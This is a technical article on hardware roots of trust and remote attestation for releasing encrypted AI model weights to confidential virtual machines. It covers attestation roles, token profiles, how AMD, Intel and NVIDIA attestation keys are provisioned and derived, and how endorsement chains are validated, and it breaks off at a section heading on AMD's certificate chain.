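# Hardware roots of trust for attesting AI workloads: keys, endorsements, reference values and trust policy

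## What hardware attestation is asked to prove, and who takes part

In remote attestation, one party judges the state of a distant machine from signed statements about its hardware, its firmware and the software it has started. A bank can use attestation to refuse transactions with a computer in an unknown state, and a company can use it to keep compromised laptops off its network. In AI, its main use is to protect the data people send to a model and the model's weights (the billions of learned numbers that make it up) on computers that somebody else owns.

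A developer might want to run a model with 70 billion parameters on a server rented from a cloud provider, in a virtual machine with eight GPUs. At two bytes per parameter, the weights take up 140 GB. They can be stored encrypted on the provider's disks with little risk. Their secrecy depends on the decryption key, typically 32 bytes long, which the developer will release only if attestation passes. If the key goes to the wrong machine, whoever controls that machine can copy the weights, and no later check can undo that.

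### Why software cannot vouch for itself

The developer cannot verify which software a server is running just by asking it, because a modified program can send the same answer as an unmodified one. The provider can modify programs through its hypervisor, the software that runs the virtual machines on a server, which can ordinarily read and write everything in their memory. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) explains that without attestation, a customer could not rule out that the host runs the workload unencrypted while reporting that it is encrypted, alters the code before loading it, or runs a different program. Some component that the host's software cannot alter therefore has to examine the workload before it starts and sign the result.

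Two cryptographic tools, hash functions and digital signatures, make this possible. A hash function turns data of any length into a short value (48 bytes for SHA-384). With a good hash function, it is infeasible to find two inputs with the same output, so the hash of a program identifies that exact program. A digital signature is made with a private key, and anyone who holds the matching public key can check that the private key was used to sign that exact message. Neither tool guarantees that the message is true, because anyone who obtains the private key can sign false statements with it.

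In attestation, a measurement is a hash of code, configuration or data, recorded before use. Measured boot builds a chain of measurements during start-up, with each stage hashing the next before handing over control. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a device with three stages: code in read-only memory, a bootloader and an operating system kernel. The read-only code measures the bootloader, which then measures the kernel. A tampered bootloader could record a false hash for the kernel, but the read-only code has already recorded the bootloader's own hash where the bootloader cannot change it. Measured boot leaves a record that somebody else can use to decide whether to trust the device, but it does not by itself stop anything from starting.

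AMD's SEV-SNP, a processor feature for protected virtual machines, applies the same idea to the initial contents of a virtual machine. A small security processor on the chip folds each page of memory into a running digest:

$$D_{i+1} = \text{SHA-384}\big(D_i,\ \text{SHA-384}(p_i),\ a_i,\ t_i,\ v_i\big)$$

Here $D_i$ is the digest so far, $p_i$ the contents of the page, $a_i$ its address, $t_i$ its type and $v_i$ its access permissions. Changing one byte of an ordinary page or loading the same pages in a different order changes the final digest.

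The first link of such a chain has nothing beneath it that could measure it. Engineers call this link the root of trust, a component that must be trusted without evidence about it. The Trusted Computing Group's *TCG Attestation Framework Part 1* (2025), an industry consortium's specification, gives the reason that nobody can detect a root of trust misbehaving. It therefore requires somebody, usually the manufacturer, to endorse the root of trust. The endorsement relies on design reviews, factory audits and physical security.

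Measuring software at start-up would prove little if the host could rewrite it a second later. The workload therefore runs in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area whose code and data the host operator's software cannot read or alter. A TEE that holds a whole virtual machine is called a confidential virtual machine, which is what the developer rents. Asad and colleagues note that SEV-SNP does not guarantee availability, since the host can always switch the machine off, and does not defend against invasive physical attacks on the running hardware. The design thus treats the hypervisor's operator as an adversary but relies on whoever guards the building, even though both are usually the same cloud provider.

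### Roles and messages

RFC 9334, by Birkholz and colleagues, is an informational document from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that publishes the internet's technical specifications. It names a set of roles and defines each by the messages it produces and consumes. Most later work has adopted this vocabulary. The document is not a standard and does not specify message formats.

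| Role | What it produces | Who plays it for the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Evidence: signed claims about its own state | The rented server, with its processor, virtual machine and eight GPUs |
| Endorser | Endorsements: signed statements vouching for an attester's key or abilities | The makers of the processor and the GPUs |
| Reference value provider | Reference values: known-good values to compare with measurements | The chip makers for firmware, the developer for the virtual machine's image |
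| Verifier | Attestation results: its signed findings about the evidence | A service that the developer runs or hires |
| Verifier owner | The policy for appraising evidence | The developer's security team |
| Relying party | A decision | The developer's key-release service |
| Relying party owner | The policy for acting on results | The developer's security team |

An organisation can hold several roles or share one with others. A chip maker that endorses its processors may also publish the reference values for their firmware and run a verifier. This is convenient, but a single company's mistake can then pass through all three stages unchecked.

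The architecture has two policies because the verifier and the relying party make different decisions. The verifier decides whether the evidence is acceptable, for example whether the signature is valid and the firmware recent enough. The relying party decides whether a machine in that state should get what it requests. Birkholz and colleagues tie this to a distinction between trustworthiness, which is a quality of the other system, and trust, which is a choice somebody makes about it. Attestation can inform that choice, but the deployer still has to make it. The deployer's trust policy covers both decisions by specifying which evidence, endorsers, reference values and results suffice for which action.

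The attester in the table is made up of several attesters. *TCG Attestation Framework Part 2* (2026), a Trusted Computing Group draft for public review, separates the host platform of a confidential virtual machine from the workload inside it. Each has its own evidence, and a verifier needs further evidence that this workload runs on that platform. The GPUs add eight more devices. If the serving software splits the weights evenly, each GPU holds 17.5 GB of them, so one bad GPU can leak an eighth of the model. RFC 9334 calls such a machine a composite device and lets a lead attester gather evidence from all the others and pass it on.

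### Two routes for the result

RFC 9334 describes two ways to route evidence and results. In the passport model, the attester sends its evidence to the verifier, gets back a signed result, and presents that result to relying parties. In the background-check model, the attester sends its evidence to the relying party, which forwards it unread to the verifier and receives the result directly.

A passport lets one appraisal serve many relying parties, but the result needs an expiry time because the server may have changed since the appraisal. The passport model also depends more on a common format for results, because parties who have never dealt with each other must be able to read them. The two IETF formats for attestation results were still drafts in May 2026, according to the reference list of *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026).

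Confidential AI systems use both routes and mixtures of them. *EnclaveX* (2026), a design for AI workloads on protected processors and GPUs, times a passport-style loop from when the attester begins collecting evidence to when it receives the verifier's result. The design's extra application-level check added about 1% to the time needed to attest the virtual machine and GPU. In the deployment described in *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026), a verifier for the GPU runs inside the confidential virtual machine. The inference software starts only after that verifier has confirmed the GPU's evidence and confidential-computing mode. Users check the virtual machine, whose attested configuration includes the GPU verifier, and rely on that verifier to check the GPU.

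The background check is the natural choice for the developer with one key to release, because there is only one relying party, and it picks its own verifier and learns the result when it makes its decision.

### One exchange from start to finish

Suppose the server has an AMD processor with SEV-SNP. The sequence would look much the same with Intel's and Arm's equivalents, which, according to Asad and colleagues, differ mostly in naming and in the firmware interface.

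1. The developer encrypts the 140 GB of weights, uploads them to the provider's storage and keeps the key in its key-release service.
2. The provider starts the confidential virtual machine from the developer's image. The security processor measures the initial contents as it loads them: firmware, kernel, initial file system, kernel command line and the starting state of the processor cores.
3. Software in the virtual machine asks the key-release service for the key. The service replies with a nonce, an unpredictable value from the verifier that will show the evidence to be newer than the request.
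4. The virtual machine generates a fresh key pair and asks the security processor for a report. The request has room for 64 bytes of the guest's own data, and the guest puts a hash of the nonce and its new public key there. The security processor adds the launch measurement, the firmware versions and settings such as whether debugging is allowed. It signs the whole with its attestation key, the private key reserved for evidence. The guest also collects signed evidence from each of the eight GPUs.
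5. The guest sends the bundle and its public key to the key-release service, which forwards them to the verifier.
6. The verifier checks AMD's signature chain, compares the measurement with the developer's reference value, and looks at the firmware versions, the debug setting and the nonce. It does the corresponding work for every GPU, then signs a result.
7. The key-release service applies its own policy to the result. If the result passes, the service encrypts the weights' key to the public key from step 4. Only the attested virtual machine holds the matching private key, so only that machine can open the message and decrypt the weights in protected memory.

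The last step makes the other six effective. The Trusted Computing Group's plain-language account, *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), explains that a verifier has no effect on security if it only logs its results where nobody looks. Here the enforcement is cryptographic, so a server that fails attestation or never attempts it cannot decrypt the 140 GB of ciphertext it holds.

### The Entity Attestation Token and its profiles

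AMD's report is a binary structure of about one kilobyte in AMD's own layout, and GPU makers have their own layouts. *The Entity Attestation Token (EAT)* (Lundblade, Mandyam and colleagues, 2025) defines a common container for such claims. The container is a signed set of name-and-value pairs about a device, and it can carry evidence, attestation results or both. The claims in the simplest example are a nonce, a serial number, a manufacturer's number, a software name and a software version. Unlike RFC 9334, this specification (RFC 9711) is on the IETF's standards track.

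Several of the defined claims matter for a server like the developer's. One holds the device's measurements of its own software, and another holds manifests from the software's maker, so a reader can tell what the device observed from what a supplier asserted. A third reports the result of each comparison with reference values as success, failure, not run or absent. A careless policy that rejects only "failure" would accept the last two. Debug status has five levels, from enabled to fully and permanently disabled. Components don't inherit claims from the token that contains them, so each of the eight GPUs needs its own debug status.

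A component with its own attestation key can also have its own signed token nested inside the main one. Lundblade and colleagues explain that this is safer than sending the tokens side by side, because an attacker could then replace a bad component's evidence with good evidence from another device.

None of these claims is mandatory, and by default a receiver ignores any it does not recognise, so two parties can both implement EAT correctly and still fail to interoperate. An attestation profile addresses this by specifying the claims, formats, keys and checks that one use of attestation requires. RFC 9711 calls a profile full if a complying receiver can decode, verify and check the freshness of every token that a complying sender creates. A profile that lets the sender pick a signing algorithm the receiver need not support is only partial, and a token must not name a partial profile in its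 profile claim.

The specification lists twelve issues for a profile to settle. Five concern encoding, such as the choice between the text format JSON and the binary format CBOR. Others cover signature formats and algorithms, how to identify keys and endorsements, the freshness mechanism, and which claims the profile requires or forbids. Identifying the verification key is required, but identifying endorsements is optional. A full profile may also assume that the receiver already has the right verification keys.

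Completeness in this sense concerns interoperability, and it is a weak standard for anyone guarding model weights. RFC 9711 includes one ready-made profile, for small devices, which specifies the encoding, allows three signing algorithms, requires a new nonce for every request and has no endorsement identifier. The nonce is the only claim it requires, so a token with a nonce, a key identifier and a valid signature satisfies it. From such a token, the developer would learn only that some known key had signed something recently.

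### Five questions that a valid signature leaves open

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) summarizes the usual checks a relying party makes: the signature chains to the manufacturer, the measurement matches a trusted reference manifest, and the nonce is fresh. It adds that the strength of the evidence depends on the TEE, the manifest and the vendor's infrastructure. A profile for releasing weights must turn those dependencies into requirements, and five questions cover them.

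Most of the cases below come from a deployed AI service that Meta built to process WhatsApp messages inside TEEs, so that features such as summaries work without Meta seeing the text. Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) describes how the user's phone checks the server's measurements as it opens a session. The security firm Trail of Bits reviewed the system for twelve weeks before launch, and its report, *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025), lists 28 issues, eight of them of high severity. Meta has since patched the vulnerabilities, according to the firm's *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026).

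1. *Where did the attestation key come from, and who else could hold it?* AMD's chips derive their attestation keys from secrets fused into the silicon, which no software is supposed to reach. On the first generation of SEV-SNP processors, researchers extracted the seed of those keys by software alone. Asad and colleagues report that the seed is enough to forge reports for any firmware version on the affected chips. The signature on such a forgery is mathematically valid, and there need be no protected virtual machine behind it.

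2. *Who vouches for the key, and for exactly what?* AMD's certificate covers one chip at one set of firmware versions, and a firmware update produces a new key with a new certificate. One of the WhatsApp findings was that the client did not compare the firmware version in the report with the version in the certificate. Trail of Bits lists this separately from the other attestation flaws, and rightly so. Without the comparison, somebody who had obtained the key for an old, vulnerable version could sign a report that gives a current one. The chain up to AMD would still verify.

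3. *With what does the verifier compare the measurements?* A measurement identifies software without describing what the software does. If someone slips a backdoor into the image before the developer records its hash as the reference value, the server will report the backdoored image accurately and the comparison will succeed. Independent review can catch this only if reviewers can connect the hash to code they have read. In the WhatsApp system they could not easily do so, because they could not rebuild the virtual machine's image and arrive at the same hash.

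4. *Which parts of the workload do the measurements cover?* The SEV-SNP launch measurement stops at the initial contents of the virtual machine. It leaves out file systems mounted later and code fetched over the network. If the developer's inference server arrives that way, an honest copy and one that sends the weights elsewhere produce the same evidence. Inputs can be as dangerous as programs: Trail of Bits found that injected environment variables, which are ordinary configuration settings, could compromise WhatsApp's confidential virtual machines.

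5. *What does the deployer's policy demand before it acts?* Evidence can be genuine, current and complete, and still come from somebody else's machine. Birkholz and colleagues make the point with laptops: a company may want only the ones it owns on its network, and not every healthy laptop from the same manufacturer. WhatsApp's attestation was not tied to processors under Meta's control. As heise online's *Writing Help* explains, an attacker could therefore have impersonated the service with any SEV-SNP processor compromised elsewhere. The developer faces the same exposure if the policy accepts every genuine AMD server, because one of those may be standing in an attacker's laboratory, open to the physical attacks that the hardware was never designed to resist.

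## Establishing where the attestation key came from

The developer's rented server signs its evidence with nine attestation keys, one in the AMD processor and one in each GPU. Anyone who copies one of these keys can forge evidence. The developer cannot examine the keys, but can ask how the manufacturer made them, who handled them afterwards, and which code on the chip can use them.

### Generating a key outside the chip or inside it

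Provisioning is manufacturers' term for installing key material on a device. A machine in the factory can generate the private key and copy it onto the chip, or the chip can generate its own key pair and send out only the public key.

Birkholz and colleagues explain that the manufacturer must keep a key made outside the chip secret, both in the machine that generates it and along the whole path to the chip. Encrypting the key on the way gives only limited protection, because it has to exist in readable form wherever the factory creates or applies it. The encryption also needs its own keys, which somebody must have installed securely beforehand. In practice, this chain of keys protecting other keys ends in physical protection, which can be a secure enclave in silicon or just a locked building with limited access.

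If a chip generates its own attestation key pair, the private key never has to leave the chip, and the public key can be sent unencrypted. The public key still needs an unbroken chain of custody, because an attacker on the production line who substitutes their own public key will get the manufacturer's endorsement for it and can then sign as a genuine chip.

Someone who copies a factory's store of private keys can impersonate every chip whose key is in it, possibly years later. Swapping public keys is more limited, because the attacker must be active while the chips are on the production line and gains only the keys that were swapped. Both ways of creating keys also depend on good random numbers, since an attacker can guess the output of a weak generator, whether it is in the factory or on the chip.

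Caliptra, an open-source root of trust that chip makers can build into their own products, has a public factory procedure. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide* describes it roughly as follows, here with the option of generating the secret on the chip:

1. Test equipment checks the new chip and moves it into its manufacturing state.
2. The chip draws a 512-bit number from its internal random number generator, and the factory burns the number into fuses, a kind of memory that accepts data only once. This number is the seed of the chip's unique secret.
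3. The chip derives an identity key pair from the secret. It then outputs a certificate request with the public key, plus an authentication code computed over the request.
4. A hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that holds the manufacturer's signing key, checks the code and signs the certificate.
5. The equipment moves the chip into its production state. Fuses record this too, so the chip can never go back to the manufacturing state.

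The authentication code protects the chain of custody. CHIPS Alliance (2025) acknowledges in the Caliptra 2.0 specification that version 1.0 on its own left a gap here, because an adversary in the supply chain could submit their own certificate request in the chip's name. But the code works only if the chip and the security module share a key, so the secrecy problem returns on a smaller scale.

The specification also lets a manufacturer generate the 512-bit seed outside the chip and load it in, so a developer who knows only that a vendor uses Caliptra can't tell where the keys come from.

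### Deriving a different key for different firmware

A fixed key in fuses can identify the chip, but it stays the same whatever firmware the chip runs. The Trusted Computing Group's Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE) makes the key depend on the firmware as well. According to *Scalable Attestation of Virtualized Execution Environments in Hybrid- and Multi-Cloud* (2023), DICE was originally designed for small devices in which a separate security chip was impractical, and its simplicity then made it popular more widely.

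In general form, the derivation is

$$C_0 = F\big(S,\ H(m_0)\big), \qquad C_i = F\big(C_{i-1},\ H(m_i)\big)$$

where $S$ is the secret unique to the chip, $m_0$ the first firmware stage, $m_i$ each later stage, $H$ a hash function and $F$ a one-way function. The Trusted Computing Group's *Hardware Requirements for a Device Identifier Composition Engine* (2024) covers the first step and permits two choices of $F$. One hashes the secret together with the firmware's hash. The other is HMAC, a standard way of mixing a key into a hash, with $S$ as the key, and it protects $S$ better.

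Keeping $S$ secret depends on the order of steps at each reset as well as on the formula. The engine reads $S$, hashes the first firmware stage and computes $C_0$. It then erases every trace of $S$ from memory and blocks access to it before starting the firmware and handing over $C_0$. The firmware cannot recover $S$ from $C_0$, and nothing that runs later can read $S$ directly.

Each stage derives a signing key pair from its $C_i$, so the same chip with the same firmware derives the same key every time it starts. The stage below signs a certificate containing the new public key and the measurement of the new stage. If an attacker changes one byte of the bootloader, the chip still produces a working key, but the key is different and its certificate contains the changed hash. The attacker cannot obtain the original bootloader's key. In Caliptra, the derivation also includes the chip's debug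 state, so unlocking the debug features changes the key as well.

DICE specifies little about $S$. The Trusted Computing Group notes that the manufacturer or the owner may know the secret, depending on how it was provisioned, and anyone who knows it can compute every key derived from it. The measurements also don't cover the engine's own code. A manufacturer may update that code through a process it controls, and the update normally leaves $C_0$ unchanged. A customer can't tell from an unchanged key what the update did, and so has to trust the update process.

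Caliptra offers a partial remedy for a secret that leaked before delivery. The chip's owner can burn up to 32 bytes of random data into the fuses, and the chip mixes them into a second identity key. Anyone who stole $S$ earlier cannot derive that key, as long as the owner registers it over a path the thief cannot tamper with. On a rented server the owner is the cloud provider, so the remedy mainly protects the provider. The developer benefits only by trusting the provider's register of second keys, and attestation was supposed to make that trust unnecessary.

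### AMD: one key for each chip and firmware version

IETF's *CoRIM-SEV* (2024) describes how AMD's security processor derives its attestation key, the versioned chip endorsement key (VCEK), from a chip-unique secret and the security patch levels of the host's firmware. AMD calls these patch levels the TCB version.

The chip can compute this key for the current version and any older one, according to *AMD SEV PKI*, documentation from the cloud vendor enclaive. A chain of hashes has this property because hashing the secret for version 6 gives the secret for version 5, and nobody can reverse the hash. If a flaw in version 5 lets an attacker read its secret, the attacker can sign as version 5 or below, but not as the repaired version 6. An attacker who obtains the chain's seed can sign as any version.

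Customers get the certificate for a chip's public key by sending AMD's key distribution service the chip's identifier and a set of patch levels. AMD's *Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) Certificate and KDS Interface Specification* (2025) states that the service generates each certificate on request and does not store it. The service also issues certificates for patch levels that AMD has not released yet, so that customers can fetch them before an upgrade.

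On the processors AMD calls Milan and Genoa, a request contains three patch levels from 0 to 127 and one from 0 to 255, which allows more than 500 million combinations per chip. AMD can hardly have collected that many public keys from each chip at the factory. Most likely, AMD keeps a secret for every chip and derives the same keys from it on demand, though its document doesn't state this. If so, the developer relies on that secret staying safe in both the silicon and AMD's own systems for as long as the processor is in use. AMD describes the service as a system of hardware security modules, which are suited to protecting such secrets.

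AMD offers cloud providers an alternative, the versioned loaded endorsement key (VLEK), which clearly originates outside the chip. AMD's *Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK) Certificate Definition* (2023) defines it as unique to a cloud provider and a TCB version. The key is derived from a 256-bit seed for each combination of provider and product line, and its certificate names the provider instead of the chip. Servers of one product line at one provider, on the same firmware version, can therefore all sign with the same key, and a leak from one compromises the others.

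The loaded key has an advantage for the developer because its signature shows that the key came from one named provider's allotment, whereas a signature with a chip key could come from any genuine AMD processor. The developer has to weigh this smaller set of possible signing machines against the larger loss from one leak. In either case, the verifier has to determine which kind of key produced the signature.

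### Intel: a quoting enclave between the chip key and the evidence

Intel's counterpart to SEV-SNP is Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), and it puts a program between the processor's certified key and the evidence. As *EnclaveX* describes the sequence:

1. The processor has a provisioning certification key, for which Intel runs a certification service.
2. A quoting enclave, a small program in its own protected area of the host, has an attestation key. The provisioning certification key signs the public half.
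3. The confidential virtual machine obtains a report about itself from the TDX module on the host.
4. The virtual machine passes the report to the quoting enclave, which signs it with the attestation key. Intel calls the signed report a quote.

Intel certifies the public half of the provisioning certification key, and that key pair is then used locally to certify the public half of the attestation key. The host can therefore create a new attestation key without involving Intel.

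It also adds to what the developer has to trust. A program holds the attestation key on a host that the provider runs, and only the program's isolation from that host keeps the key secret. A different program holding an attestation key could sign anything, so the verifier should establish which quoting enclave held the key before it believes the quote. The factory question still applies, but to the provisioning certification key, one step up the chain. The developer has to ask Intel where the secret behind that key came from and whether Intel kept a copy.

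### NVIDIA: an identity key that signs a boot-time key

Eight of the nine keys on the developer's server come from the GPU maker. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs how NVIDIA's H100 makes them. The reconstruction is based on intercepted traffic between the drivers and the hardware, which was compared with patents and talks.

1. During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a device identity key into the GPU's fuses and issues a certificate for its public half.
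2. When the GPU starts, code in read-only memory loads the first firmware stage and checks that it is authentic.
3. The GPU mixes its fused secret with measurements of particular firmware and derives an attestation key pair from the result.
4. The device identity key signs a certificate for the new public key.
5. The attestation key signs the GPU's reports.

The NVIDIA GPU's keys follow the DICE pattern, with the identity key fixed for life and the attestation key changing with the firmware. Unlike AMD, NVIDIA does not have to issue a new certificate for every firmware version, because the GPU certifies its own attestation key.

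What happens before step 1 is less clear. A key in fuses may have come from a generator on the chip or from one in the factory, and the fuses look the same either way. It is also not certain which part of the GPU handles the keys. A talk by NVIDIA's engineers assigned attestation to one internal processor, while NVIDIA's patents assign it to another. Gu and colleagues consider the difference immaterial to security because both processors are inside the trusted boundary. That is reasonable for someone who already trusts the whole GPU, but a developer who wants to know which code can reach the identity key needs to know which processor handles it.

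NVIDIA has disclosed more about its BlueField-3 network processor. *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*, an NVIDIA document, describes three certificates. One is created during production and stored in write-protected memory, and the device generates the other two at every boot. The first of those two contains a hash of the hardware configuration and the first changeable firmware. The second contains a hash of the runtime firmware, and the private key for that certificate signs the measurements. Nothing in the document suggests that publishing the same details about GPUs would make them less secure.

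### Keys that only look hardware-backed

Many servers have a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that stores measurements and signs them with a key it does not release. Birkholz and colleagues point out that a TPM does not collect measurements itself. Another component has to supply them, so the verifier has to trust both. If the firmware supplies a false hash, a genuine TPM with a well-guarded key will still sign it.

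A software TPM is a program that accepts the same commands as a TPM chip and returns signatures in the same format. Its private key is in ordinary memory or a file, where whoever administers the machine can copy it. A verifier can't tell the two apart from the signature, only from who endorses the key and for what, so a policy that requires "a TPM signature" without naming acceptable endorsers admits both.

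With a virtual TPM, the cloud host runs such a program for each virtual machine. This is useful against an intruder inside the virtual machine, who cannot reach the host's memory. It does not protect the developer from the host's operator, who is the adversary here and could read the key or have the virtual TPM sign any measurements. The evidence therefore amounts to the provider's assurance that its server is in order. The developer may have good reason to accept that assurance, but it does not prove that the provider's software is locked out.

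The RATS vocabulary allows all of these. Birkholz and colleagues set no minimum for the environment that produces evidence, and their examples of key protection range from process isolation by an operating system to hardware that resists attackers who open the chip, disturb its power supply or measure its emissions. A vendor can therefore describe a software TPM correctly in attestation terms. The profile has to specify the kind of root it will accept, including whether the root is fixed in hardware or is changeable software.

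A verifier can still trust a software key if hardware-signed evidence supports it. In *EnclaveX*, a module in the guest's kernel signs hashes of the running AI application with a key that no chip maker has endorsed. The module receives this key from an attestation service only after submitting hardware evidence for the virtual machine and its GPUs, and the hardware's boot measurements include the module. The service makes the key outside the machine and sends it in, which again raises the question of whether the key stays secret in transit. *EnclaveX* addresses this by running the service in its own TEE, which users can attest.

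### Binding a workload's key to attested state

In the developer's exchange, the virtual machine generates a key pair, and the key-release service uses the public key to encrypt the key that decrypts the weights. The pair is generated in ordinary software. The service should release the key to the 140 GB of weights only if the private key is inside the machine that the evidence describes.

Valid evidence and a valid key do not by themselves show that the key is held in the protected environment. Reddy, Tschofenig and colleagues (2026), in *Key Attestation for Entity Attestation Tokens (EAT)*, an individual draft that the IETF has not adopted, call this problem key substitution. A party presents genuine evidence from a protected environment while proving possession of a private key held elsewhere. If the verifier checks the evidence and the key separately, both checks pass. In the developer's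 case, the key to the weights would then go to whoever holds that other private key.

The draft closes the gap by requiring the verifier to establish several things together:

- The evidence contains the workload's public key, under the attestation key's signature, along with the verifier's nonce.
- The other party proves during the protocol that it holds the matching private key, for example by signing a certificate request with it.
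- The public key in the evidence is the same one that the protocol used.
- The evidence describes how the environment protects the key, for example whether anyone can extract it and whether it originated there.

AMD's report can carry the first of these as a hash in its 64 bytes of guest data. The second takes a slightly different form in the developer's exchange, because a party without the private key cannot open the encrypted message.

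The last item is the hardest to satisfy. AMD's security processor signs whatever 64 bytes the guest supplies, without checking where they came from. The signature proves that software in the attested virtual machine requested a report containing this public key, but not that the software generated the private key itself or will keep it. That depends on what the measured code does. Reddy and colleagues require the attested environment to generate and hold the key, and on SEV-SNP the way to enforce this is to read the code behind the launch measurement.

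A key obtained from the hardware still depends on the guest's software to keep it secret. The Linux kernel documentation's *The Definitive SEV Guest API Documentation* describes a call that lets a guest request a key derived by AMD's firmware. The firmware returns the key itself to the guest, which then holds it in memory like any other secret, where a carelessly written program can leak it.

### What to ask a vendor, and what counts as an answer

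The developer needs separate answers for the processor and the GPUs, and for every key type that the verifier will accept.

| Question | What would answer it | What would not |
|---|---|---|
| Who or what generated the original secret, and who can still derive keys from it? | A provisioning document that covers every copy, including those in the vendor's certificate service | "The key is in hardware" |
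| How does the public key get from the chip to the certificate authority? | A description of how the factory authenticates each request, and an audit of the factory doing it | A certificate that verifies |
| Which changes to firmware or debug state change the attestation key? | The derivation formula with all its inputs | "The device supports DICE" |
| Which code can use the private key or the secret beneath it, and which of that code escapes measurement? | An isolation design with a list of updatable parts, preferably with source code | "Only trusted firmware has access" |
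| Does the key belong to one chip or to many? | The definition of the certificate's identifier fields | The name of the processor |

A customer who wants to establish where an attestation key came from starts with the hardware vendor's documents, because every other kind of answer refers back to them. OpenPRoT is an open firmware project that runs on other companies' security hardware. Its *Attestation* document leaves key storage and derivation to the hardware vendors, and requires them to document how the root of trust starts up, where it stores secrets, how it derives keys, where its isolation boundaries lie and which algorithms it supports. A customer can use the same list to ask a vendor for documentation.

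Published documents also let outsiders test a design. AMD publishes the software interface of SEV-SNP, and *Formal Security Analysis of the AMD SEV-SNP* (Paradžik, Derek and Horvat, 2024) presents a mathematical model of it that covers attestation and key derivation. The analysis found a weakness in the design of the messages between guests and the security processor, with consequences that included compromised attestation reports. A design that outsiders cannot analyse is just as likely to have such a flaw, and customers are less likely to hear of it, so the finding should not count against AMD's openness.

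Certification helps if its scope matches the question. For instance, NIST, the US standards institute, runs a validation programme for cryptographic algorithms. A pass shows that a product computes its signatures correctly, but not whether anyone copied the key in the factory. The developer should ask which version of the product the evaluators examined, which attacks they considered, and whether they visited the provisioning sites.

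Open designs provide more information about how keys are derived and isolated. Microsoft, AMD, Google and NVIDIA founded Caliptra, an open root of trust, in 2022. Bryankel (2025) writes in *Caliptra 2.1*, a post on Microsoft's Azure blog, that each release comes with source code, documentation, test cases, coverage reports, formal verification by outside firms and independent security reviews. According to the specification, Caliptra is planned for use in Google's and Microsoft's own cloud chips and AMD's server chips. OpenTitan's *Identities and Root Keys* describes how OpenTitan, another open root of trust, derives its identity keys.

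With such a design, the developer can check from the source code that the chip can generate its own secret and that later firmware cannot read it, but cannot check that a particular factory used that option or that the finished silicon matches the code. Caliptra's specification leaves chip fabrication, physical countermeasures and testing after manufacture to the companies that adopt it, and the provisioning guide also leaves them to secure the provisioning systems.

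Those remaining points need an independent audit of the factory. A useful report names the sites, products and dates covered, and is based on auditors tracing public keys from the chips to the module that signs the certificates and checking for any place where a private key or seed could leave. Vendors can reasonably decline to publish all of this because it would help an attacker, but they can show it to customers in confidence. If a vendor will do neither, the developer has only the vendor's word for where the key came from, and should record that as an assumption in the trust policy.

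## Checking the endorsement chain and who stands in it

Anyone can generate a key pair and sign a convincing imitation of the server's evidence, so a valid signature proves little until someone the developer already trusts has linked the public key to a real chip. Manufacturers usually do this with a certificate, a signed statement that ties a public key to a name and some properties.

*RATS Endorsements* (Thaler, Birkholz and Fossati, 2026), an IETF draft that extends RFC 9334, describes endorsements as the verifier's usual source of facts about a machine's lowest layer, which has no layer beneath it to measure it.

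### What an endorsement can claim

A manufacturer can endorse several different things, and the claims go out of date at different speeds.

| Claim | Example | What would make it untrue |
|---|---|---|
| This key is in our hardware | AMD's certificate for one chip's attestation key | Somebody extracts or copies the key |
| This type of device resists these attacks | A security certification for a processor model | A new attack, or a configuration that the evaluators did not cover |
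| This firmware version has this status | A statement that version 6 has no known vulnerabilities | The next vulnerability that somebody publishes |

Claims about resistance to attack often come with conditions. A certification might apply only if the chip's serial number is in a certain range and its firmware has a certain configuration. Thaler and colleagues describe how a verifier should handle such conditional endorsements. It starts with the unconditional claims, adds every claim whose conditions are met by the claims it already has, and repeats until a pass adds nothing new. It has to repeat because one endorsed claim can be the condition for another. Meeting the conditions shows only that a claim applies to this device, and the deployer's policy must still determine whether the claim is good enough.

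Statements about firmware status go out of date fastest. The draft applies the same timeliness rules to them as to evidence, so a certificate that is valid for several years is poorly suited to carrying them. AMD avoids the problem by putting only the firmware's patch levels in its certificates. The developer has to check a more current source to find out whether those levels are still safe.

A list of trusted endorsers is also not enough, because each endorser should be trusted only for its own components. An operating system vendor may be a good authority on its own system but not on the processor. Thaler and colleagues suggest recording which components each endorser may endorse in the appraisal policy, in the evidence, or in both. The policy is safer because the developer controls it. For the rented server, it would accept AMD's endorsements of the processor and NVIDIA's endorsements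 of the GPUs, but not either company's endorsements of the other's chips.

### The validation procedure

Storing every chip's public key in a verifier is impractical when there are many chips, so manufacturers use a root key to sign certificates for a few intermediate keys, which sign the certificates for devices. For the TPMs in NVIDIA's network switches, a common root certifies an intermediate authority at headquarters, which certifies separate authorities for the factories. If one factory's signing key leaked, NVIDIA could revoke that factory's authority and keep the root.

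The verifier checks such a chain in six steps, all of which have to succeed:

1. Load the root certificate from the verifier's own store. The developer must have obtained it beforehand and checked its fingerprint (a hash of the certificate) by an independent route. Programmers call this pinning the root.
2. Check each intermediate certificate's signature with the key above it. Confirm that the intermediate may sign certificates and belongs to the right product, because one root can stand above switches as well as processors.
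3. Check the signature on the device's certificate, then compare the device identifier and firmware version in the certificate with those in the evidence.
4. Check the validity dates of every certificate against a clock that the server's operator cannot set.
5. Check whether the issuer has revoked any certificate in the chain, and verify the signature and date on the revocation information itself.
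6. Check the signature on the evidence with the public key from the last certificate.

The IETF's RFC 9334 makes verifiers and relying parties responsible for validating the whole path, including revocation. It also requires them to protect the store of trust anchors against unauthorized changes, since an attacker who can add a root can pass every later step. Some vendors help with the first step by publishing fingerprints. NVIDIA's *NDIS Platform Root Certificate* lists fingerprints for a platform root and for the intermediates of one family of switch trays.

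### AMD's chain: ARK, ASK and VCEK

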